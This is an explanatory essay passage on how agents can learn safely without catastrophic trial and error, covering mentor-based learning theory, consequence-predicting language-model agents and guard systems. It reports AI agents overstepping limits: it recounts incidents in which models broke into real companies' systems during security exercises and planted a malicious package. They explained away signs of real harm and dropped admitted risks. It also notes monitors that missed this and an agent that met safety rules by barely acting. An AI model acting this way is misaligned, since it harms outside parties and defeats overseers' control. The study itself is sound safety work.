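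One solution is to assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a set of policies, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. Take the policies of the form "cross if the gap in traffic is longer than *x* seconds". For a single gap, one value of *x* tells the pedestrian to cross and another tells them to wait. For two gaps of different lengths, no *x* tells them to cross in the shorter one and wait at the longer one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the world of 10,000 coin tosses, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit with the number of tosses. If the VC dimension is finite and situations aren't too concentrated in any small region, an agent can reduce both its extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking the mentor towards zero.

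### Learning by asking a mentor

That paper dealt only with staying alive. It left open whether an agent could also learn to do its job well in a world with traps, with one life and no resets. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can. Their agent starts with no data about the world and never sees a reward. It learns only from the mentor's answers, roughly as follows:

1. The agent observes the situation.
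2. It keeps a set of candidate policies, each with a weight that reflects how well the policy has matched the mentor's answers so far. A weighted vote proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even the most similar one is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
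5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
6. Now and then, at random, it also asks in order to update the weights.

The third step makes the agent cautious by requiring a stored "go" as support for stepping out. Suppose the vote is to step out when a car is 78 m away. A stored "wait" for a car at 77 m doesn't count as support, however similar the situation.

The similarity assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, limits what can go wrong when the agent transfers an answer:

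difference in outcome between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action there ≤ *L* × distance between the situations

In the full problem, "outcome" means the probabilities of what happens next. If *L* is 0.001 per metre and a car is at 78 m, using the answer for 80 m adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The agent must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the stored ones, but it doesn't have to know *L*, and the distance doesn't have to be physical.

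The proof multiplies two small numbers: the number of times the agent acts differently from the mentor, which the voting keeps down, and the harm each time, which the threshold limits. A longer run gives more opportunities for an accident, so it needs a tighter threshold. With the right settings, the total extra risk over the run goes to zero as the run gets longer. A catastrophe can eliminate at most all the reward in the run, which is proportional to *T*, the number of steps. The expected loss from catastrophes is therefore at most about *T* multiplied by a shrinking risk, which is sublinear in *T*.

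Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy. If the agent goes to hell, its regret is *T* − 1 when the mentor goes to heaven but zero when the mentor also goes to hell, so the guarantee is useful only if the mentor performs well.

### What the guarantee costs

Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear, but only just. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on each is

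*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. A pedestrian who considers only the distance of the nearest car has one dimension, and adding its speed makes two. A camera image has thousands. The next table shows what the formula gives for the share of steps on which the agent asks.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
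|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The formula leaves out constants, so the numbers show how the requirement grows and are not forecasts. They are also upper bounds, so a real agent might need fewer questions. The requirement grows because the agent has to cover the space of situations with answers, and the number of answers needed rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded answers at the start, which could considerably reduce the number of questions.

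Other assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The agent must judge perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and the failures of disagreeing networks described earlier show how far current methods are from that. It must observe everything relevant, so the theory doesn't cover a car hidden behind a van. It must also know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because preparing the candidate policies takes too much computation.

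In the model, the agent can also always wait for the mentor's answer before acting, however urgent the situation, but a pedestrian halfway across the road may not have time to wait.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an earlier agent, Mentee, that also leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, can do better, and hands over control less and less. But it has to calculate probabilities over all computable worlds, which no real machine can do. Its guarantee also covers only how well it does from its current position and ignores any earlier losses.

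Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, whereas Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents explored for themselves while a person blocked their dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking if the overseer can recognise every dangerous action, but they doubt that this is possible in complex environments. A mentor there may never take certain dangerous actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise them when an agent is about to take them.

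### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit by following a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance from that situation.

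The paper first shows that caution is necessary. An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar situation infinite. Standard learning methods for such problems do begin by trying each action at least once.

But caution isn't always enough. Suppose every situation the agent meets is at distance *T* from the familiar one. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns 1 − *LT*, which is ruinous when the run is long. The agent can tell the two apart only by committing. If it never commits, it is safe in the bad world but loses *T* in the good one. If it commits once, it loses *LT* − 1 in the bad world. This is Heaven or Hell with a safe third option added.

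Between these extremes, the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, whose radius is the natural logarithm of *T* (about 14 for a million steps), and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside this region. Within each cell, it commits until the results show that committing there does harm, and abstains there from then on. If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, though again only barely when there are many dimensions.

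This agent does have accidents, but it learns from mistakes that are bad but recoverable, and the radius limits how bad they can be. The proof works because harm increases gradually with unfamiliarity, so the agent can stop before a mistake becomes ruinous. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in itself, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The model doesn't fit death, because a pedestrian who is killed can't make up the loss later.

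### A stranger at the kerb

An adult who has never seen or heard of a car, and who has only the sight of the first one approaching to go on, cannot know what would happen if they walked in front of it. Cars might pass through people harmlessly, and no amount of thought about this one sight would rule that out.

A stranger can learn that a car is dangerous without being hit if a local warns them. One sentence is enough, and the stranger can apply it to other cars because they are similar, though perhaps not to a tram. The local has to know the danger and be there to give the warning before the stranger steps into the road.

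From the safety of the kerb, the stranger can see how fast cars move, that they don't always stop, and that everybody else waits for them to pass. In Liaw and Plaut's model, by contrast, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

A stranger to traffic who has nobody to ask and can learn nothing more by watching must either stay on the kerb or risk crossing. In practice, hardly any adult would be so ignorant of the danger, because smaller, survivable accidents have already taught them that fast, heavy things hurt, and a car is similar enough for that knowledge to apply.

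## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

A language model is an AI system that learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text includes warnings about almost everything people do with computers, including people's accounts of deleting databases, paying the wrong person and running commands that wiped a disk. A language-model agent, a program that lets such a model click, type and run commands, can therefore often predict what an action will do without having tried it.

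*Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) found that GPT-4 and similar models could reliably answer questions about what an action requires and what it will change. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a harder task, predicting exactly what a text-based environment would return after an action. In a simulated household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time, and 77% after seeing three examples. In a simulated web shop, it was right 59% of the time, and the examples didn't help. A much smaller model trained on tens of thousands of recorded attempts, including failed ones, reached 99.9% in the household and 79% in the shop.

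A safety check does not need an exact match, since the agent only has to predict that a file will be gone, not how the computer will report it. But the results suggest that training on general text gives an agent a rough world model, and that experience with the particular system makes that model much more accurate.

### From a list of actions to a choice

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an early agent of this kind, WebDreamer, which applies the look-ahead loop to websites:

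1. A language model looks at the page and lists several possible actions. In one example, the agent could open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box.
2. The model drops the candidates that are clearly irrelevant.
3. For each of the others, it describes in ordinary language how the page would change.
4. It scores each predicted outcome 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if it would have gone wrong. It does this several times and takes the average. Three scores of 1 and two of 0.5, for instance, would give 0.8, which is what "Electronics" received.
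5. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again. It ends when the model chooses to stop, when it runs out of steps or when it keeps repeating an action.

On copies of three websites, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted without simulating outcomes first. A third agent, which tried actions for real and reset the site to undo them, completed 26.2%. On the classified-ads site, that agent took about 12 minutes per task, while WebDreamer took about three and the agent without simulation about one. Researchers can't reset a real shop after placing an order, so they tested only WebDreamer and the agent without simulation on live websites. In one set of 100 live tasks, WebDreamer completed 37%, compared with 26% for the other agent.

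Predicting one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model began to generate actions that were not available on the predicted page, and all the candidates started to look equally promising.

Like the V-JEPA 2 planner, WebDreamer scores only progress towards the goal. It has no separate test for harm, so an order charged to the wrong person's credit card could score 1.

### Adding a test for harm

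Several systems from 2026 add such a test. *SeerGuard* (2026) screens the instructions given to a phone agent and checks the predicted consequences of its actions before they run. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides a guard for agents that operate a computer. A language model receives the proposed action and a list of safety rules, then predicts the immediate change on the screen and any later effect on the task. If it predicts a violation, the guard sends the agent an explanation and a request for another action.

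The purpose of predicting is to catch delayed effects. In one of their examples, an agent changes the computer's main version of Python, the programming language, to get a project running. The project now works, but other services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that checks only the current screen would probably classify the change as a harmless upgrade.

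On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety hazards, the predictive guard in *SafePred* raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%. The share of tasks completed rose from 22% to 35%, because the guard's advice also helped the agent when it was stuck. On web tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the page, rule-following rose from 55% to 98%. On OS-Harm, the agent used 248,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task instead of 133,000. The delay tripled, but a guard without prediction was just as slow.

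The evidence for foresight itself is weaker than these figures suggest. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them both with no guard and with a guard that did not predict consequences. *SafePred* raised this to all 44. General safety instructions in the prompt also achieved 44, but the agent did so by avoiding action, and it completed only one task.

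### Whether the forecast does the work

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the idea with four recent models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a required forecast for every relevant action that could block the action. The table gives scores out of 100 for office-style computer tasks.

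| Model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Completion: no forecast | Completion: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Requiring forecasts made all four agents safer here, but they used 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, they used 3.2 times as many. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

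The forecasts were least reliable at identifying dangers, so they could again be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of them. Several of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested recognised far fewer risks when the harm was more than one action away.

They also gave the Qwen agent irrelevant text in place of the explanation. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. The interruptions alone may therefore explain much of the gain in safety, though Shan and colleagues largely ruled this out for their robot arm.

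Better forecasts might not have helped much either. In another version, the guard ran each action in a separate copy of the system and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Knowing the result of one action did not stop the agent from breaking a rule later.

Agents that can choose whether to look ahead often choose badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models access to an exact simulator in four kinds of task, including Sokoban and crossing a frozen lake with holes in it. Average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of cases, though its success at crossing the lake rose from 77% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick used it almost every time, and its average success fell from 35%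 to 27%. Results got even worse when the researchers required models to use the simulator.

The simulator was accurate, so the problem was how the agents used it. Some kept replanning without moving. Others asked it only about a plan they had already settled on, when they could have learned more by comparing several. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the agents in the November 2026 tests behaved similarly. In the office-style tasks, they changed their action about 90% of the time after asking for a forecast, but the change made them safer at most 20% of the time.

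### Knowing a risk and taking it anyway

An agent can also fail to use knowledge it already has. ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, made this easy to study without real damage by using a language model to imitate the agent's tools, such as a bank account or a file system. ToolEmu has 144 test cases with 311 tools.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents on these cases and selected 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. They turned each record into three tests. In the first, a model read a short summary and said whether the agent's action was risky, for instance deleting files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. In the second, it judged the full record. In the third, it took over as the agent just before the risky action.

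The models identified the risk in more than 98% of the summaries and 78.2% of the full records, but acted safely only 13.3% of the time when doing the work themselves.

Two features of the design exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which agents had failed, so 13.3% doesn't measure how often agents act safely in ordinary use. But these features can't explain why a model would label an action risky in one test and then take it in another.

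Reminding the agent about safety helped, and a separate check helped more. In the check, a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action after reading a summary of the situation. This copy had no information that the agent lacked, but it did not have to complete the task itself. GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour rose from 9% to 54% with the reminder and 72% with the check. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 5%, 17% and 45%.

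### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

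In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. An internal research model decided it had found a sealed replica of the internet, broke into several systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

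Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model went on to attack somebody else's system.

Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new output as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

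Anthropic's researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the original plan every time. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

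Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

### Why thinking further ahead does not correct a false premise

Suppose a pedestrian wrongly believes that a busy street is a film set where every car will stop on cue. However many times they imagine crossing, they will predict that nobody gets hurt, because each prediction starts from the same belief. Looking further ahead adds detail to their plan but doesn't correct the belief, so they would still walk into traffic.

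Evidence can correct the belief if the agent weighs it properly. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then sees five independent signs, each four times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real rise from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99 (4⁵ = 1,024), or about 91%. If the agent explains away each sign as the mark of a very good simulation, it remains 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated.

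Even if an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation, going ahead may not be justified. If completing the exercise has a value of 1 and harming a real company has a value of −1,000, a 1% chance of harm means an expected loss of 10. The agent should then stop and ask, even though it is probably right.

In replays where Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and was then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced what it was doing 7% of the time. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

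The model may never have held the false belief. Anthropic reported in July that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones, but it now considers that claim too strong. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed weak signs of doubts that were missing from its written reasoning. If the model had such doubts, its failure was closer to the one Tang and colleagues measured, in which an agent recognises a risk and takes it anyway.

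A second model is an unreliable safeguard if it depends on the first model's account of the situation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, but they would have caught the other incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

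The correction also has to address the mistaken premise. Opus 4.7 was already working on the premise that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

### Whether agents will learn from their mistakes in time

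People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this kind of overconfidence matters. Some expect it to disappear as agents improve. An agent that keeps making the same simple mistake is worse than a person at learning from experience, and they doubt that such an agent could threaten humanity. They also see little point in repairing the particular weaknesses of the first dangerous system, because other systems with different weaknesses will soon exist, and nobody can predict what the more capable ones that follow will be bad at.

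Others think an agent could be capable enough to design its own successor, engineer organisms or run an enormous construction project, yet need far more examples than a person to learn that its reasons for thinking something safe are often wrong. A better system developed later would not help if this agent caused a catastrophe first. They also expect any remedy to spread easily, because both the companies that build agents and the people who use them want to avoid this kind of accident.

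Results from Anthropic's newer models give the first side some support. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. They took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the rate on real systems could be lower. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined with each released model, possibly because of changes in training.

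But developers brought about this improvement from one model to the next, and the second side is worried about what a single agent does before anyone corrects it. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and could see the consequences of its mistake during hundreds of them. It couldn't learn from the mistake while it was treating those consequences as part of the exercise. In tests by Tang and colleagues, models' general ability had almost no correlation with the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it (−0.06), though all of those models are now old.

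The second side has the better case for current agents, because an agent has to notice a mistake before it can learn from it. It is unknown whether much more capable agents will notice their mistakes in time, and they would have to notice an irreversible mistake before making it.

Some precautions, such as letting a model abandon its task, make sense whether or not looking ahead can replace learning from mistakes. The internal research model began looking for other targets after its own had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a working way to abandon the task and a promise of no penalty for using it, the model gave up within four turns every time.
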